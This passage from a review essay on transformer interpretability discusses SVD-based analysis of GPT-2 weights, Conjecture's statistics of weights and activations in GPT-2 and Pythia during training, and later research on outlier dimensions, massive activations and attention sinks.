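One reader pointed out that singular vectors are unstable when their singular values are close. If M were diag(3, 3), (1, 0) and (0, 1) would be valid singular vectors, but so would (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71). On the vector (0.71, 0.71), fire, flame and table all score 0.71, so the theme disappears. When two singular values are nearly equal, a little noise in the weights can mix their vectors in the same way.

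Millidge agreed in principle but said a badly drawn graph had made the values look closer than they were. He replotted them for an OV circuit, where they fell roughly exponentially with no two neighbours very close. The new plot answers the objection better for OV circuits than for MLP layers, where he described the decline as a power law. In a power law, neighbouring values get proportionally closer further down the list, so instability could be one reason the themes fade there. *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (2026) avoids the problem by finding representative tokens for a head's whole subspace, which stays the same however the vectors within it rotate.

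Another objection was that the SVD finds too few directions for features in superposition. It can return no more directions than the rank of the matrix, and they must be at right angles to each other. Millidge agreed, but thought the SVD might still find a fair number of the important directions, or useful averages of related features if the network stores them close together. He said the team was also working on sparse coding. He accepted that the network might use combinations of several singular vectors rather than individual ones, which his method could not rule out.

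A third reader compared the results to latent semantic analysis, an old information retrieval technique that applies the SVD to a table of how often each word occurs in each document. The resulting dimensions are also interpretable, so the themed lists, particularly the loose associations in the earlier layers, might simply reflect which words occur together. The reader suggested testing this, but neither author replied. The random-matrix control does not address this possibility, which seems to me the most serious gap in the original evidence.

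The method's purely linear picture conflicted with Conjecture's polytope paper. Millidge defended that picture as a place to start, since the residual stream is a running sum and, apart from LayerNorm, reading from it and writing to it are linear operations. Black was more cautious, calling linear features low-hanging fruit and doubting that even a complete set of them would fully explain a network's behaviour. The hand labelling somewhat supported his caution, since some directions clearly mixed several topics.

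### What later work confirmed and changed

Other researchers soon used the token lists as a routine tool. *Tracing Facts or just Copies?* (2025), for example, applied them to attention heads in GPT-2 and the much larger Pythia-6.9B. *Talking Heads* (2024) cited the post and used singular vectors to study how heads in different layers communicate.

The biggest correction concerns QK circuits. In *Beyond Components*, a 2025 NeurIPS paper, Ahmad, Joshi and Modi found interpretable directions in the QK circuits of GPT-2 small by looking at how the directions respond to the words of a prompt. In one head, a direction separated names such as "Kevin" (average score +3.52) from actions such as "gave" (−4.44). Another direction in the same head picked out the first token of any text. Millidge, who had failed to find such directions, was therefore roughly right to guess that the structure was there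 but that the vocabulary was the wrong place to look for it.

*Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features* (Franco, Loughridge and Crovella, ICML 2026) offers a reason to expect such structure. The researchers trained a small artificial model with known features, in which an attention head had to respond when one feature appeared in the current token and another in an earlier one. After training, the head's strongest pair of singular vectors matched those two features. They also proved that this must happen if the features are spread evenly in all directions and the head responds to a single pair of features. The match is approximate if the features overlap only slightly.

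Nobody knows a real model's features in advance, so Franco and colleagues tested whether a few singular vectors account for most of a head's attention to a token, as they should if singular vectors match features. In heads of Pythia-160M that handle a task about names, one to four of the 64 singular vectors were typically enough. The effect grew during training and vanished when the researchers randomly rotated the singular vectors while keeping the singular values. This control is stricter than the random matrices used in 2022, because it changes only the directions. The results still don't show that each vector stands for one concept a person could name.

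In the same experiment, the vectors that contributed most to attention in Pythia often had some of the smallest singular values, so the largest singular values don't necessarily mark the most important directions. Ahmad and colleagues found a similar problem in an OV circuit. One direction in layer 11 looked like the source of feminine pronouns because it had a very large singular value (22.07) and top tokens such as "herself" and "her". But it was almost equally active when the right answer was "he" (0.755) and when it was "she" (0.774), so it did not help the model choose between them. A direction in layer 10 with less than half the singular value did distinguish the two (−0.273 against 0.652). This example illustrates Millidge and Black's earlier warning that weights show only which transformations are available.

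Ahmad and colleagues also measured how many directions a task needs, a question similar to one a reader had asked Millidge. They learned which directions to keep and, outside the QK circuits, replaced activity along the others with activity from an altered prompt. Keeping about 9% of directions gave 70% accuracy on a task about names, compared with 79% for the full model. On a pronoun task, keeping about 3% gave 75% accuracy, compared with 77% for the full model. The method did less well on a task comparing years, with an exact-match score of 0.33.

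To change the model's predictions, they set several pronoun directions to the values typical of the opposite gender and added the difference directly to the final residual stream. This turned 83.5% of "he" predictions into "she", but only 4.7% of "she" predictions into "he". When they amplified the change fivefold, both figures reached 100%. Directions found by the SVD can therefore control an output, as Millidge and Black hoped, though changing every prediction took several directions at once and amplification.

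In *From Weights to Concepts*, Gentile, Dall'Asen and colleagues (2026) made the image and text model CLIP less sensitive to misleading cues by strengthening or weakening individual singular vectors, without retraining the model. They also found that listing the words nearest to a direction can miss part of its meaning. For example, a direction for "a red apple" may be labelled just "red" or just "apple". Their method instead builds a description from several related concepts.

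Results in *Finding Usable Weight Mechanisms with Tiled SVD* (Manvi and Tajreen, 2026) partly explain why interpretability rises with depth. Manvi and Tajreen pushed the residual stream of Gemma-2-2B along directions taken from its weights, then compared the change in the model's token scores with the scores that the unembedding matrix predicts. For MLP layers, the rank correlation was close to zero in the first six layers and about 0.91 in the last. Early directions may therefore look meaningless because later layers transform them before they affect the output, and a token list doesn't account for this.

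Manvi and Tajreen also argued against decomposing the whole matrix. They cut each matrix into blocks of columns and applied the SVD to each block. In the middle of the network, an average direction from a block accounted for 0.122 of an MLP layer's output on real text, compared with 0.015 for a direction from the whole matrix (both after subtracting a random baseline). But the comparison favours blocks, because directions from different blocks can overlap, so the same output can be counted more than once. Directions from the whole matrix are at right angles to each other. The default settings use 36 directions, so the average for the whole matrix could not exceed 1/36, or about 0.028. At 0.015 each, 36 directions would account for over half of the output.

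Researchers still use whole-matrix SVD on MLP layers. In *SVD as a Fast Interpretability Method for Transformers*, also at ICML 2026, Xue and Andrzejak paired each direction that detects a pattern in the input with the output it triggers, and measured how much each pair contributes to GPT-2's predictions. They report that this takes orders of magnitude less compute than methods that train a second network, such as sparse autoencoders.

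## The statistics of weights and activations in GPT-2 and Pythia

The singular value project tried to work out what particular directions in a network mean. Millidge also led a survey of much simpler properties, such as how large a network's weights and activations are, how they are distributed and how they change during training. He and Eric Winsor published it as *Basic Facts about Language Model Internals* on 4 January 2023. They argued for looking broadly at a large, poorly understood problem before studying any one circuit in depth. Such statistics could not explain what a network does, but they could rule out some explanations and suggest where to look next. The post showed only a few of the graphs, so readers had to trust that the rest looked similar.

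### Measurements on finished GPT-2 models

Millidge and Winsor first plotted how often each value occurs in the residual stream of GPT-2 medium. The histogram looked close to a Gaussian, or bell curve, in both the first block and block 10. They had partly expected this, because a sum of many independent contributions tends towards a Gaussian and the residual stream is a running sum. The weights also looked Gaussian, which was harder to explain. One of their guesses was that weights start out Gaussian and training barely changes them.

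A few coordinates of the residual stream lay far outside the bell curve. These outlier dimensions were the same for every token and persisted from block to block. Among the first 64 coordinates of GPT-2 small, one stayed strongly positive and one strongly negative. Setting the outliers to zero made the model's predictions much worse. Millidge and Winsor suggested that the outliers might act as a constant offset, hold useless values, or play some real part in the computation. A reader pointed out that deleting useless values should do little harm.

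They also compared the norms of the weight matrices, meaning the overall size of their entries. The norms of matrices that write to the residual stream (the attention output and MLP output matrices) grew from block to block. The norms of matrices that read from it stayed roughly constant, sometimes after a sharp drop in the first blocks. The growth was much weaker in GPT-2 large and XL than in the two smaller models. The post gave no reason for the growth, but one plausible reason is that the residual stream vector gets longer as blocks add to it, so a later block has to write a longer vector to have the same relative effect.

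### Why the singular values rule out purely random weights

Millidge and Winsor plotted each matrix's singular values from largest to smallest and found that they followed a power law, with each value proportional to a fixed power of its rank. The values near the end of the list fell faster than this.

Purely random weights would look very different. If a matrix has 4,096 rows and 1,024 columns, like an MLP input matrix in GPT-2 medium, and its entries are independent draws with mean 0 and standard deviation σ, a result called the Marchenko-Pastur law puts its singular values between about

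σ(√4096 − √1024) = 32σ and σ(√4096 + √1024) = 96σ

The largest value is then only three times the smallest, whereas it would be 32 times the smallest if the values fell with the square root of their rank.

A matrix can therefore have a Gaussian histogram and still be far from random, because a histogram doesn't record the position of each entry. Shuffling the entries of a trained matrix would leave its histogram unchanged but move its singular values back towards the random range, so the power law is evidence that training has arranged the weights.

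Millidge and Winsor suspected that the pattern came from the text. They measured how each token's occurrence varied with every other token's across 100,000 sequences of 1,024 tokens. The singular values of the resulting matrix, about 50,000 by 50,000, followed a very clear power law. Residual stream activations in GPT-2 small also showed a power law. They concluded that the weights probably mimic the data. The evidence is weak because power laws are common and, as they noted, the one in the data differed from the one in the weights.

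Later work suggests that the singular values of the weights depend on the training method as well as the data. *Muon Outperforms Adam in Tail-End Associative Memory Learning* (2025) compared two optimisers, the algorithms that turn errors into weight updates. Weights trained with Muon had nearly equal singular values, while those trained with Adam, the usual choice, had uneven ones.

The data do affect the weights, however. Staats, Thamm and Rosenow (2024), in *Small Singular Values Matter*, compared weight matrices from BERT, Pythia-410M and Llama-3.1-8B with the Marchenko-Pastur law. Where singular values fell outside the range expected for a random matrix, their input directions tended to line up with the main directions along which the layer's activations vary.

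Their results also count against one of Conjecture's interpretations. Millidge and Winsor took the sharp drop at the end of the list as a sign that the network was not using all its dimensions. Staats and his coauthors deleted one tenth of the singular values at a time and measured perplexity, a score for prediction error. In Pythia's MLP matrices, deleting the smallest tenth raised perplexity more than deleting tenths from the middle. According to the abstract of the NeurIPS 2025 version, the smallest tenth can be the third most influential after fine-tuning.

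### The dispute over "nearly Gaussian"

Readers objected to the post's headings. One found that exponential curves fitted some of the histograms well and Gaussians did not, even with the outliers ignored. This reader thought the graphs were evidence against the idea that a language model is a collection of small independent heuristics, because the sum of such heuristics should look Gaussian. Another had found in unpublished work that activations were closer to a logistic distribution, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails than a Gaussian. A logistic variable falls more than four standard deviations from its mean about once in 700 draws, compared with about once in 16,000 for a Gaussian.

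Conjecture accepted the correction in *Basic facts about language models during training*, published on 21 February 2023. In new fits, GPT-2's activations fell between a Gaussian and a logistic distribution, and the weights also had heavier tails than a Gaussian. Since weights start out Gaussian, training must have changed them substantially, which was evidence against the January guess that they stay near their starting point.

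The correction doesn't affect the argument from singular values, because the Marchenko-Pastur law holds for independent entries from any distribution with finite variance. Random logistic weights would therefore have nearly the same singular values as random Gaussian ones. So the heavy tails in the histogram don't explain the power law, although the February post treated the two as supporting each other.

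### Pythia during training

The February study used Pythia, a set of open models from EleutherAI that were all trained on the same data in the same order. Each model had 142 checkpoints, 1,000 training steps apart. Conjecture analysed five models. It called them 19M to 1.3B after their parameter counts, but they are now called 70M to 1.4B.

In the attention query, key and value matrices, the weights began Gaussian and shifted rather suddenly to a heavy-tailed shape around step 20,000 of roughly 140,000. The MLP weights shifted within the first few thousand steps. None of the standard distributions Millidge tried, including a Gaussian, a logistic and a power law, fitted the final weights well.

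He asked whether the change around step 20,000 might be due to the learning rate schedule, which sets the size of the updates. A member of the Pythia team replied that the rate rose over the first 10% of training, or about 14,300 steps, and that nothing special happened at step 20,000. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025), a later paper on the same family of models, reports that the rise ended near step 2,000, which makes the schedule an even less likely cause.

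The attention output matrix was an exception, as its weights stayed mostly Gaussian throughout training and its singular values stayed close to those of a random matrix. Conjecture could not tell whether the matrix was poorly trained or this was somehow the best arrangement. Staats and colleagues found the same contrast between attention output and query matrices in all three of their models, so the contrast is not unique to Pythia. In one Pythia block, the output matrix's directions began to line up with the activations after 1,000 steps but later lost most of that alignment. Deleting the matrix's largest singular values still hurt predictions, so it is not simply noise.

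The norms of the MLP weights rose quickly, peaked between steps 20,000 and 40,000 and then declined. The decline was smaller in larger models, and in the largest the norms mostly levelled off. Conjecture guessed that weight decay, a training rule that pulls weights slightly towards zero at each step, caused the decline. It also guessed that training might offset the smaller weights by enlarging the LayerNorm parameters, which are usually exempt from weight decay. No experiment tested either idea.

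Merrill (2024), in *Investigating pretraining dynamics and stability with OLMo checkpoints*, found a different pattern in OLMo 7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. Its overall weight norm fell throughout training, with no initial rise. OLMo's LayerNorm has no learned parameters, so weights can evidently shrink without LayerNorm compensating, but that doesn't show what happened in Pythia. A direct test would be to train the same Pythia model with and without weight decay and compare the norms.

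Conjecture also checked when the singular directions from its earlier project formed. At each checkpoint, it listed the top 20 tokens for each of the 30 strongest directions and counted exact matches with the final model. Matches were rare until late in training, then increased roughly exponentially. The early directions were unreadable, and readable ones appeared long after the weight distributions had stabilized. Even then, their meanings continued to change. The counts may understate the similarity to the final model, because exact matching is strict and directions with similar singular values can mix. Still, the result suggests that simple statistics stabilize well before a model's representations do.

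### Starting a model from the final distribution

If training always ends with a similar distribution of weights, a model could be initialized with that distribution. A commenter on the February post set out what each result of trying this would mean. Faster training would show that standard starting weights are poor. Unchanged speed would mean that the distribution is a side effect of learning. Slower or failed training would mean that something in the account was wrong. Millidge predicted, with low confidence, a small speed-up, because the model would skip only the short phase in which it matches the general shape of the data.

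Conjecture's *Addendum* reported no such training run and found no formula for the final distribution. The commenter had suggested shuffling the weights of a trained model, which needs no formula. But shuffling preserves only the histogram, not the power law, so it would test only part of the idea.

The addendum offered a toy model instead. Suppose two blocks each multiply the residual stream by a random Gaussian matrix, W₁ and W₂, and add the result. Together they apply

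(I + W₂)(I + W₁) = I + W₁ + W₂ + W₂W₁

The entries of W₁ and W₂ are Gaussian, but the entries of their product W₂W₁ are not, and deeper networks contain many more such products. At depths of about 10 to 20, the simulated distribution looked similar to that of the trained weights in a 16-layer Pythia model. Conjecture inferred that the architecture might shape the weights more than the data does, nearly the opposite of its January conclusion.

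The toy model predicts that weights in later layers will be closer to Gaussian. The prediction roughly held for the matrices that write to the residual stream but failed for those that read from it, some of which developed heavier tails. The comparison was also made by eye, so the toy model is at best a partial explanation.

### How much depends on the random seed

Each of these curves came from a single training run. A reader suggested comparing each model with the version trained on data that still contained duplicate documents. Conjecture found nearly the same patterns in both versions, although in the 1.3B model the jump in the attention weights at step 20,000 was much sharper in one version than in the other.

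Van der Wal and colleagues provide a much better test. They trained 45 new Pythia models, which brought the total to ten runs with different random seeds at each of five sizes from 14M to 410M. They summarised the weights at each checkpoint with statistics such as norms and singular values, and used a statistical model to divide each run into five phases. Most runs of a given size went through the same phases in the same order. At 160M, which Conjecture called 125M, the second phase change came at about step 18,000, with a standard deviation of only 800 steps across seeds. This is close to Conjecture's step 20,000, though the phases are not a direct measure of heavy tails.

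The 410M models were less regular. Two of the ten runs became unstable and performed worse. Among the other eight, the second phase change came at about step 35,000, with a standard deviation of 24,000. The general patterns Conjecture found are therefore probably reliable, but the exact timing in a single run of that size is not very informative.

### What outlier dimensions are for

In Pythia, outliers were almost absent from the first two blocks, had fully formed by the third or fourth, stayed about the same size through the middle of the network and shrank in the last few blocks. Conjecture thought that such precise control suggested the outliers served a function rather than being a numerical accident. It guessed that an interaction between the Adam optimiser and LayerNorm caused them.

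The question matters in practice because outliers make models hard to compress. If one activation is 1,000 and the rest are near 1, an 8-bit format covering −1,000 to 1,000 has steps of about 8, so the other values all round to zero.

Kaul, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *From Attention to Activation*, tested both halves of Conjecture's guess on GPT-2 models they trained themselves. They measured kurtosis, which is 3 for a Gaussian and higher for heavier tails. Activations had a kurtosis of 140 after training with Adam and about 3 after training with plain gradient descent. Adam scales the update for each weight separately, which can favour particular coordinates. When they rotated the gradients before Adam processed them, the outliers disappeared with no loss of performance, which strongly supports the Adam half of the guess. To test the other half, they replaced LayerNorm's separate scaling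 factor for each coordinate with a single shared one, and the outliers remained. The separate factors are therefore not necessary for outliers, but normalisation itself could still be a cause.

Most recent work concerns a more extreme case called massive activations, in which a few tokens, usually the first token or punctuation, have activation values thousands of times larger than normal. These tokens often also act as attention sinks, which many heads attend to regardless of their content. A head's attention weights must add up to 1, so it still has to attend somewhere when no token is relevant.

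In *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026) explain how the two can be connected. Like Conjecture, they found that the large values appear early, persist and vanish near the end. One or two early blocks write them into the residual stream, and late blocks cancel them by writing values of the opposite sign. Between those blocks, normalisation makes the affected tokens' vectors almost identical. For example, if each vector is rescaled to length 2, (1000, 1, −2, 0.5) becomes about (2, 0.002, −0.004, 0.001), and (1000, −3, 1, 2) becomes about (2, −0.006, 0.002, 0.004). The nearly constant vector works like a built-in parameter, which heads can use as a fixed place to put unneeded attention.

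Sun and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter models with different settings to see whether models need this arrangement. The sink ratio measures how common attention sinks are.

| Setting | Largest activation | Sink ratio | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 3,818 | 46.0% | 10.1 |
| Extra normalisation after each block | 520 | 44.7% | 9.8 |
| Normalisation replaced by a bounded function of each coordinate | 153 | 61.0% | 10.0 |
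| No weight decay | 12,275 | 33.8% | 10.4 |

Changing the normalisation nearly eliminated the massive activations but left the sinks in place and the predictions just as good. Kaul and colleagues had shown the reverse by letting attention weights add up to less than 1, which cut the share of attention going to the first token from 46% to 4% but did not remove the outliers. So a finished model may depend on its outliers, as Conjecture's deletion test showed, even though a model trained differently can do without them. Conjecture was partly right on both counts, since outliers can have a function and still be a by-product of the training recipe.

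Gallego-Feliciano, McClendon and colleagues (2025), in *Hidden Dynamics of Massive Activations in Transformer Training*, tracked the ratio of the largest activation to the median during the training of Pythia models from 14M to 12B parameters. In the first and last few layers the ratio peaked early and then fell, but in the middle layers it rose until training ended. Conjecture had reported that the largest values peak and then slowly decline. Both findings can be true if typical activations shrink faster than the largest ones. For instance, if the maximum fell from 300 to 240 and the median from 0.3 to 0.2, the ratio would rise from 1,000 to 1,200. A five-parameter formula fitted the ratio curves closely. Conjecture had hoped to find a similar fit for weight norms.

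OLMo again differs. Merrill found most of its outliers in the early layers, including ten in the embedding layer, and at most one in each layer after the twelfth.

Researchers still disagree about how the early blocks produce massive activations. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) traces them to the normalisation and weights of a single layer. Sun and colleagues attribute them to MLP layers that multiply two projections of the same input, so that the output grows with the square of the input's size when the input points in the right direction. This account assumes that the layer's nonlinearity leaves such inputs almost unchanged. *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (2026) found that the assumption holds in only a few models, and that massive activations instead appear when one particular coordinate of the MLP's input passes a threshold.
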